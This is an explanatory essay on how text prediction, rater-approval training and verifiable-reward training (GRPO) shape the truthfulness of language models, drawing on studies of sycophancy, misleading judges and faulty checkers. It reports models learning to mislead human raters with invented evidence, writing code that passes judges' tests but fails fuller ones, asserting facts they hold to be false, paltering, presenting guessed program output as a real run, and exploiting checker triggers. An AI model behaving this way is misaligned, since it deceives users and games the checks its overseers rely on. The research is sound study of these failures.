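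The reply works best where writers are careful and their errors scatter, because the best prediction there is usually true. It works worst for unseen birthdays, even though nobody has written anything false about them. Suppose a model perfectly represents its own ignorance, including that it has never seen this name and that every date is equally likely. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, its loss on the date in the obituary is $\ln 365$, or 5.90. If it puts half of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, the loss rises to 6.59, because obituaries contain a date there instead of "I don't know". The model with the lower loss fills in a date when it writes an obituary, even though it represents its ignorance equally well.

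## What rater approval rewards

A rater who knows that a stranger's birthday is not on record may prefer "I don't know" to an invented date. Rater approval can then reward the honest answer, which text prediction penalises in an obituary. It can also reward the invented date if raters like definite answers and can't tell that the date is invented. The outcome depends on what raters choose and how training uses their choices.

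### From choices to a reward

To turn raters' choices into a score for each answer, developers typically assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer $y$ has a reward $r(y)$, and that raters choose it over another answer $y'$ with probability

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half of the time. With a gap of 1, the answer with the higher reward wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, it wins 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, so an answer that wins 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a lead of 0.41. In the knuckle example, the credulous raters' invented rewards were 1.4 for the myth and 0.6 for the truth, so they choose the myth 69% of the time. The careful raters choose the truth 92% of the time.

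The reward model learns to give high probability, under this formula, to the choices raters made. Training uses a log score, as in text prediction, so a perfect reward model would predict raters' choices with well-calibrated probabilities. If raters choose an agreeable falsehood over a correction 60% of the time, the model gives the falsehood the higher reward. More comparisons from the same raters only make its estimate of that 60% more precise.

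In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this process makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They divide answers to a prompt containing such a belief into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one ("mixed pairs") can raise one group's rewards relative to the other's. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in these pairs determines which group gets the higher average reward.

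That average can favour one kind of answer even when the other wins more often. Suppose there is one correction and ten equally common agreeing answers. Nine of these are tactful and beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and beats it 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the mixed comparisons. But its average lead in log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or −0.09, so the reward model scores the correction higher than the agreeing answers on average.

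If raters prefer answers that take the user's side, the reward model can learn to favour agreement with the user, even when users are evenly split on every controversy.

### From the reward to the answers

Training then adjusts the policy to maximise its average reward, minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model. The best possible policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

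$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{k r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $k$ is the strength of the tilt towards high reward. Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for this strength, which is the inverse of the $\beta$ used here. Substituting the policy $\pi^*$ into the definition of divergence shows that the whole objective equals $\beta \ln Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is fixed, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

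Training on rater approval enlarges a majority among raters, whereas text prediction would copy a split among writers. The knuckle example had a $\beta$ of 0.2, so its tilt strength is 5. At that strength, the formula raises the myth from 55% of answers to 98.7% with the credulous raters, and the true answer from 40% to 99.98% with the careful raters.

Shapira and colleagues' central theorem gives the size of the change. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Then

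$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A(y),\, e^{k r(y)}\big)}{Z}$$

Agreement with the false belief rises exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponentiated reward $e^{kr}$ across the starting model's answers. The new rate of agreement is the starting model's average of $A e^{kr}$ divided by $Z$, its average of $e^{kr}$. Subtracting the old rate leaves the covariance of $A$ and $e^{kr}$, divided by $Z$.

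In the simplest case, the model chooses between two answers, one that agrees with the user's error and one that corrects it. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, the reward for agreeing is 1 higher than the reward for correcting, and the tilt strength is 1. The agreeing answer's weight becomes 0.3 × 2.718, or 0.815, while the correction's weight stays at 0.7, so the model now agrees 0.815 / 1.515, or about 54%, of the time. At strength 2, the multiplier is 7.39 and the rate is about 76%. The table gives the rate for several degrees of preference among raters, all starting from 30%.

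| How often raters choose the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.00 | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 39% | 49% | 76% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 22% | 16% | 5% |

When training strongly favours answers that raters approve of, even a slight preference among raters has a large effect on the model's answers. The effect is just as large when raters prefer answers that correct a mistake.

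The starting model's own knowledge gives some protection because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, a model that rarely agrees with the error has little agreement to amplify. If it agrees 1% of the time, a reward gap of 1 raises the rate to only 2.7% at strength 1 and 6.9% at strength 2, but to 60% at strength 5.

Because the reward is in an exponent, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually persuasive, have a reward of 3. Agreeing answers then have an average reward of only 0.3. If the model again starts out agreeing 30% of the time, a tilt of strength 0.5 lowers that rate to 26%, but a tilt of strength 2 raises it to 71%. A developer who tested the model after light training would conclude that it was becoming more truthful.

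### How often real reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues then measured the tilt in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions from sources including TruthfulQA and added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another version, the user doubted the model's first answer and asked "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and compared the average rewards.

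On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score, so these reward models scored the correction higher more often than not. The figure was similar across different reward models and question sets, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model. However, the researchers instructed a model to produce both kinds of answer, while the theorem is about answers that the starting model gives without such instructions.

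They also tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N, instead of training a policy. Drawing more answers selects more strongly for high reward. This made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the other prompts. Optimising for approval therefore did not consistently increase or decrease sycophancy.

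A model trained with full reinforcement learning was more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts than the model it started from, even though most prompts tilt the other way. The theorem allows this because a few large gaps can outweigh many small ones. Some sycophancy is also present before this stage. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that base models already defer to a claim in the prompt, though they rarely drop a stated answer when the user objects.

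One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above the starting model's level. In the two-answer case, it equals the reward gap of 1 and keeps the agreement rate at 30%. But the penalty applies only where the user is wrong, so somebody has to know which beliefs are false, and that information has to come from a source other than the raters' choices.

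### Higher approval without better answers

Raters who sincerely want the truth can still miss errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known correct answers to test whether training exploits this. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. Both models had 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards.

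The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and once with a reward model that had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people mostly judged programs by running a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

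The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The judges did not know which model had produced an output. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, which they could run. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
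|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, from general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They worked at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both times and writing slightly more tests for the later programs.

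The judges' comments and the outputs suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model often switched from arguing for one answer to arguing for the other, which made its errors easy to spot. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. After training, the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests the judges thought up. In one case, its program passed all of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

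Wen and colleagues also ran the training with a reward for matching the true answer, and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model had learned to pick the right option, but the reward did not depend on how well it explained its choice, and its weak explanations left many judges unsure. The same training method improved whichever of correctness or approval it rewarded, with little improvement in the other.

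The experiment does not show that training on approval always has this effect. The programming reward was a weak automatic check modelled on people's habits, and the judges had limited time. The description of the reading data lists only the question and the answer options as the model's input, although some of the model's arguments quote the passage. If the model often lacked the passage, it had little chance of becoming more accurate and could gain approval only by sounding right. Best-of-N results published two years later by Shapira and colleagues suggest the narrower conclusion that optimisation makes errors more common where the reward favours them and less common where it doesn't.

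### Does the model lose track of the truth or stop reporting it?

A model that makes more false claims after training may represent the facts less accurately than before, or it may represent them just as well but assert something else. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a simulated shop to try to distinguish these two possibilities. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth.

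A customer who can see only the prices asks an assistant about a feature, such as whether a phone supports 5G. In the assistant's instructions, the researchers wrote that the cheapest product had the feature, wrote that it didn't, or left this unspecified. They compared a model before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

| What the assistant's instructions stated | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
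|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Satisfaction rose too, and more than 80% of the trained model's responses got the top rating. In the last row, the assistant had access to the fact but still usually stated the opposite.

Liang and colleagues also devised a measure, the Bullshit Index, for how far a model's claims depend on what it represents as true. For each statement, they asked the model a separate multiple-choice question and took the probability of the relevant option as its belief $p$, between 0 and 1. They recorded its explicit claim as $y$, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The index is

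$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r_{pb}|, \qquad r_{pb} = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average beliefs behind the claims of "true" and "false", $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of claims that are "true". The quantity $r_{pb}$ is an ordinary correlation between a number and a yes-or-no variable.

Suppose a model believes four statements are true with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the others false, the correlation between its beliefs and claims is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it calls the first and third true and the others false, the index is 0.86. A model that lied about every statement would also have an index of 0.01, because its claims would depend on its beliefs as much as an honest model's do. Its correlation would be negative, though, while the honest model's would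 be positive.

Training raised the index from 0.379 to 0.665. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became "uncommitted" to reporting the truth more than it became confused about it. After training, it often made claims that it rated as unlikely in its multiple-choice answers.

The index is an imperfect measure of indifference, however. In the example with four statements, suppose the model calls everything true except the statement with a belief of 0.1. Its index is 0.35, even though its claims depend entirely on whether its belief is above some low threshold. Part of the rise could therefore come from a lower threshold for saying "true", rather than from claims that ignore belief. The trained model did claim the feature less often when it was absent than when it was present, so its claims still depended somewhat on the facts. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that preference training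 can worsen a model's calibration, which makes the probabilities a less reliable guide to what the model represents.

The case that a model has stopped reporting something it still represents is strongest when the fact is in the prompt, and weaker for errors the model makes in its own reasoning. Wen and colleagues tried to detect errors in a programming model they had trained by examining its internal activity. Their method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately built to write them, but it did little better than chance on their own model. The method may have looked for the wrong signal, or the model may not have represented its flawed programs as wrong.

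Approval can also reward misleading people with literally true statements, which is called paltering. Liang and colleagues counted cases of it, such as praising a fund's past returns and omitting its risks. Checking the answers sentence by sentence for factual errors would miss it. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop and by 7.9% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. It also became the most harmful of the four habits they tracked, measured by how badly customers then chose.

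### What users prefer

Many of the people who rate chatbots are users with a stake in the answer. In a *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how such people respond when a chatbot sides with them in a personal conflict. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, they first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. In 2,000 cases where a Reddit forum's community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster 51% of the time.

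In three experiments with 2,405 people, participants got either affirming or challenging answers about a conflict. Some read about invented conflicts, and others discussed a real one of their own over eight rounds of chat. Affirming answers made participants more convinced that they were in the right, by 43–62% for the invented conflicts and by 25% in the live chat, and 10–28% less willing to apologise or make amends. One of the researchers told WTOP that making the wording more neutral made no difference (*AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users*, 2026), as the effect came from what the model told people about their actions.

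Cheng (2025), an earlier version of the work, reported that participants also rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A reward model trained on such ratings would favour agreement. But these conflicts have no answer key, so the study compares models with a human consensus, which can be wrong.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. That person shares any misconception in the prompt, and so may choose an answer that agrees with it because it looks correct. They have not tested this, but users who rate answers during their own chats are in this position.

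In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. Users had complained that it was enthusiastic about any idea they proposed, including harmful ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that it was "too agreeable", according to Jacobs in *Your AI assistant isn't confused, it just wants to agree with you*. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on momentary likes and dislikes in training, as Gubailovsky (2026) recounts in the Russian magazine TechInsider. This was one update with no controlled comparison, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings. But it does show that people can approve of single answers without approving of the model that results. For example, they may like each compliment but still object to an assistant that compliments everything.

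Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found experimentally that users' approval of sycophancy has a limit. Their 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 tasks, such as dividing money, forecasting the stock market and updating beliefs on evidence. They made some of these decisions after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. The researchers instructed another version to be more sycophantic. Participants rated that version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

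The two findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared affirming answers with challenging ones, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic model with a more sycophantic one. People may like some agreement but dislike too much of it. If so, rewarding a model for their approval would still favour moderate sycophancy over impartiality, but it would not push the model to agree with everything.

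### Is sycophancy growing?

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether each generation of models is more sycophantic than the last, as might be expected if users reward agreement and developers train on their ratings. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the upward trend since 2024 is small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Even if the trend is real, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction.

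In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, a Stanford study from November 2026, Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Eleven of the findings concerned sycophancy or deception, and six of those had largely disappeared in newer models, including the finding that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. The only one of the eleven that had grown stronger was that models praise something more when the user has said that they like it. These results are more mixed than the headline of Gubailovsky's article about the study, which said that models flatter more and more.

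Models now abandon their answers much less often. Jacobs cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed their answers roughly 60% of the time when users challenged them. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), which covers four years of releases, also found that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on its generation.

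These studies measure different behaviours, and one can change without the other. Developers can easily use an answer key to test whether a model abandons a correct answer, but there is no key for judging its praise of a user's favourite poem. That may be why models now abandon correct answers less often while such praise has become more common, though none of these studies tests this explanation.

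Short tests may also understate sycophancy in practice. Calacci (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 users and gave models this context before testing them. Models tended to become more agreeable, and a stored profile of the user had the largest effect, increasing agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sycophancy also varies by subject. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Willison in May 2026, Claude was sycophantic in 38% of real conversations where people asked for guidance about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. A model can therefore keep to its answers in a trivia test and still be sycophantic when a regular user asks about their marriage.

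### When approval carries information about truth

Rater approval does not have to reward error. The theorem holds for any property of an answer, so it applies to truth as well as agreement. Rater approval makes true answers more common exactly when truth covaries positively with the exponentiated reward across the starting model's answers. When the tilt is weak, this only requires true answers to have a higher average reward than false ones. With a reward model that fits the raters' choices, the condition is that raters favour the truth on average, though not every time, when they compare a true answer with a false one.

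Rater approval can favor the truth even if raters check the facts in fewer than half of the comparisons. Suppose that raters who check always choose the true answer, and raters who don't check choose an agreeable falsehood 70% of the time. If they check a share $c$ of the comparisons, they choose the true answer in $c + 0.3(1-c)$ of them, which is more than half once $c$ exceeds about 29%. Suppose also that the starting model gives the falsehood 30% of the time and the tilt strength is 5. If raters check 20% of the comparisons, training raises the falsehood's rate to 59%. If they check half, training lowers it to 2%.

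Small improvements in rating can therefore reverse the direction of training. Developers can make such improvements by telling raters to look facts up, giving them search tools and source documents, paying them for accuracy, or having doctors rate medical answers. Rater approval also has an advantage over an answer key, because a competent rater can judge whether an explanation is misleading as well as whether its conclusion is right. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured corrections on most prompts, so ordinary preference data already contain some information about accuracy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors on tasks with correct answers by 0.12 standard deviations, despite its sycophancy. That benefit may come more from other parts of its training than from rater approval.

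The calculation assumes that checking works equally well throughout training. Wen and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt this. Their judges had relevant experience, tools and a financial incentive, yet they accepted more wrong answers from the model after it was trained than before. As a model gets better at winning approval, a growing share of its remaining errors are ones that raters miss. Raters who can tell the starting model's true answers from its false ones may therefore be unable to do the same for the trained model.

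Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes and giving raters help from other models. Wen and colleagues list several kinds of help, including written critiques, automatically generated tests, splitting a task into smaller parts, and debates between models. They add that most studies have not tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors.

What raters know also depends on when they rate. A customer in Liang and colleagues' shop who rates the assistant at the end of the chat knows only that the phone sounded good, but would know whether it has 5G if they rated the assistant a week after the phone arrived.

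## What verifiable reward checks, and what it leaves unchecked

If an assistant tells a customer that a phone supports 5G, the customer can test the claim by trying to connect to a 5G network, rather than judging how convincing the assistant sounded. Verifiable reward brings this kind of test into training. A checker decides whether an answer gets a reward, so a persuasive tone doesn't help.

### One training step

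A popular algorithm for this kind of training is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, and the checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. Suppose the answer key for the knuckle question is "no", and two of the model's eight answers say there is no link. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two passing answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58. Training raises the probability of each token in the passing answers and lowers it for each token in the others. The updated model then answers the next question. If all eight answers pass,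 or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

If only one of the eight answers is right, its advantage is 2.65, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when it is rare. Text prediction, by contrast, would penalise a model for favouring an answer that few writers give. But the model has to produce the correct answer before training can reinforce it. If it does so 1% of the time, a group of eight has an 8% chance of containing that answer.

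Unlike the other two objectives, therefore, verifiable reward gives no credit to a popular or persuasive wrong answer when the checker is right. Seven well-written answers that repeat the myth and cite invented statistics all get zero. Shapira and colleagues describe the difference in terms of where a bias comes from. If a reward model favours agreement with the user's mistakes, it may accurately reflect the raters' preferences. If a checker favours such agreement, its specification is faulty, and its author can correct it without changing what anybody prefers.

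*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that GRPO reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake. The value of the training therefore depends on what passing the check shows about an answer.

### What a pass establishes

| Checker | What a pass establishes | Claims it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Mathematics, and anything else that somebody has stated formally |
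| Unit tests | The program gave the expected result on every tested input | How a program behaves |
| Answer key | The final answer matches the stored one | Questions with a short answer that somebody knows or can compute |
| Later outcome | The predicted event happened | Predictions with a deadline |
| Model with a rubric | The grading model judged that the answer met the listed criteria | Almost anything |

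A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. But somebody has to translate the statement being proved from ordinary mathematics, and the checker doesn't check that translation. For example, "every whole number that is both even and odd is greater than a million" has a valid proof, because there are no such numbers, but its author presumably meant something else. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including empty statements of this kind and statements that nobody could prove. In another system, a model translated answers into formal statements before trying to prove them, and 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct.

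Unit tests miss any error that they don't trigger. A sorting program that crashes only on an empty list passes every test that uses a longer one. When researchers gave the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by as much as 29%. Tests can also be too strict. In one audit, 61.9% of the tests that a language model had written for repaired code rejected the correct repair.

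Checking against an answer key mostly fails by rejecting correct answers, for instance when the key contains "1/2" and the model wrote "0.5". According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86–93% of correct answers. On general science questions, where answers vary more in wording, they accept 35–58% of correct answers. Answer keys also contain mistakes. About 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong.

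Checking a prediction against what later happens avoids some of these problems, because whether it rains tomorrow doesn't depend on what whoever wrote the answer key believed. But the reward arrives late, somebody has to decide whether drizzle counts as rain, and a correct prediction may be luck. For example, a forecaster who predicts rain every day is right whenever it rains.

A model with a rubric can grade answers that no simple rule could check. Suppose the rubric for the knuckle question has two criteria, "says that studies have found no link" and "explains this clearly and kindly". The first works like an answer key that accepts different wordings. Grading the second requires the sort of opinion a rater would give, so the reward is partly rater approval again, with a model in place of the rater. Even the first criterion depends on what the rubric's author knows and how the grading model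 interprets the answer.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that illustrates both weaknesses. Compared with a panel of stronger models, a weak grading model wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical questions and 19.8% on science questions. As training went on, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the answers did not in fact meet rose from 39% to 65%. A strong grading model showed no such trend. But when other models compared whole answers without using the rubric, they still preferred those from before training on 78.4% of prompts. A better grader can't fix a rubric that leaves out what matters. (That verdict on the rubric was itself a matter of preference.)

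Some developers replace the outside answer key with the model's own most common answer. This again rewards what is popular, but among the model's answers rather than among writers. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drew 64 answers to each problem in a mathematics test and found that the most frequent answers were generally correct, the rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between could be either. Such a key can't correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time, and training can make the mistake more common. In one run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

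### Checking a guess against a text

Calling a reward "verifiable" means only that a program can compute whether an output passes. In Dong and colleagues' Reinforcement Pre-Training experiment, for example, a model writes eight chains of reasoning about how a passage continues, each ending in a guess. A guess earns 1 if it matches the passage byte for byte and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. This rule leaves nothing to opinion, but it doesn't check whether the passage is true.

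In one sample, the model's reasoning focuses on predicting what the author wrote. The passage is about calculating the length of a vector and has reached the words "go over some". The model considers words that commonly follow that phrase, such as "examples", "steps" and "methods", and tries to predict what came next "in the original". It uses the topic of vectors only as a clue to the wording. Its guess is a claim about the text, and passing the check does show that this claim is true.

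In the invented knuckle example, replacing the log score with a verifiable pass/fail reward would also make the popular myth more common. Ordinary text prediction favours a model that gives the myth 55% of the time, the true answer 40% and "I don't know" 5%. Under the pass/fail reward, that model would earn an average of 0.55² + 0.40² + 0.05², or 0.465, while a model that always gave the myth would earn 0.55.

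Dong and colleagues trained a model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, which are mostly correct. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. A checker that doesn't test for truth can therefore make a model more accurate, as long as the text it checks against is mostly true.

### When the checker is wrong

Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so correct answers lead by

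$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Correct answers still earn more reward on average under both checkers, because they are accepted more often than wrong ones, by about 90 percentage points with the rule-based checker and 50 with the language model.

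If the errors are random, a positive lead is often enough for the model to improve. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which reduced the lead to 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for training without errors. But another model, Llama 3.1 8B, collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards.

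A checker's errors can do far more damage when they depend on something in the answer, because the model can learn to produce whatever triggers them. In an experiment on simple arithmetic, Gupta and Joshi built a checker that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. The model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. They conclude that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. In experiments on text prediction, Krestnikov similarly found that models largely ignored scattered errors but learned consistent ones.

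Incomplete tests don't always have this effect. The original tests for MBPP, another programming benchmark, accept 15.3% of programs that a fuller set rejects, though inspection showed that only about half of those were wrong. Training with the original tests inflated the reward but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, apparently because the model found no reliable way to exploit the gaps.

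Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *TruthRL* that rejecting correct answers can also ruin training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions using retrieved documents. A correct answer earned 1, a false one −1 and "I don't know" 0. A simple rule checked the answers in one training run, and a language model checked them in another. Their truthfulness score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones.

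| Model | Correct | False | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 5.3 |
| Trained with the rule | 0% | 3.6% | −3.6 |
| Trained with the language model | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 |

The model trained with the rule declined to answer about 96% of the questions, probably because the rule rejected correct answers in unexpected wordings. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time on some question. With a perfect checker, its average reward for answering is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.50. If the checker rejects 40% of the correct answers, only 45% of the model's answers pass, and the average reward falls to 0.45 − 0.55, or −0.10, which is less than the reward for "I don't know".

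The model trained with the rule is truthful 96% of the time by Lin and colleagues' definition, which counts "I don't know" as truthful, but it is useless. A language model also did the final scoring, which could favour the model trained by a similar judge, but two other judging models gave much the same score (35.6 and 39.7). Better checkers do not always help this much. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where replacing a rule with a far more accurate checker improved results by only 0.8 points.

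### Reasoning that nobody scores

Crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4. The method is invalid, but the answer is right, so a checker that reads only the final answer would accept it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so the invalid step is reinforced as much as the correct result. But each step of the written reasoning also makes a claim, and a user may rely on it.

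*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba that often writes a Python program in the middle of its answer. Asked for the distance between two points, the model wrote a program, followed by "output: 10.816653826391969", and then gave the correct answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. The output is numerically right, but the model had no means of running the program. It predicted what the program would print and presented that prediction as the result of a run. A checker that compares only $3\sqrt{13}$ with the answer key would reward the whole text.

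A model can also answer from memory, even when it writes out reasoning. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same Qwen model only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published later, the Qwen model reproduced none of the missing text and answered only 2% correctly, so it had very probably seen the MATH-500 problems in training.

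In other cases, the task requires an explanation that the checker doesn't test. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which the model must state a general rule, but the checker tests only whether that rule classifies the given examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one model listed the examples' labels instead of stating a rule.

Right answers and good reasoning tend to go together. Wei and colleagues scored their model's reasoning before training and found an average of 92% for correct answers, 12.1% for wrong ones and 50.2% overall. Training that rewarded only outcomes raised the overall average to 56.6%. But the larger number of correct answers would account for about two-thirds of this rise even if the average scores for correct and wrong answers had not changed.

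Developers can score the reasoning too, but this is hard to do well. Wei and colleagues tried three ways of adding a reward for it. One raised the reasoning score to 59.1% but slightly reduced truthfulness, and the other two lowered the reasoning score to about 55%. The step-by-step graders that some developers use may also reward style. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model lost 43% of the reward it had gained from such a grader when the researchers rephrased its answers.

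### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues tested whether models become more accurate under verifiable reward because they learn from the checker which answers are right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, with increasingly uninformative rewards.

| What earned a reward in training | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
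| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The random reward contained no information about mathematics, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. GRPO compares answers within a group, so if most of the randomly rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too. The gain therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers happening to be correct.

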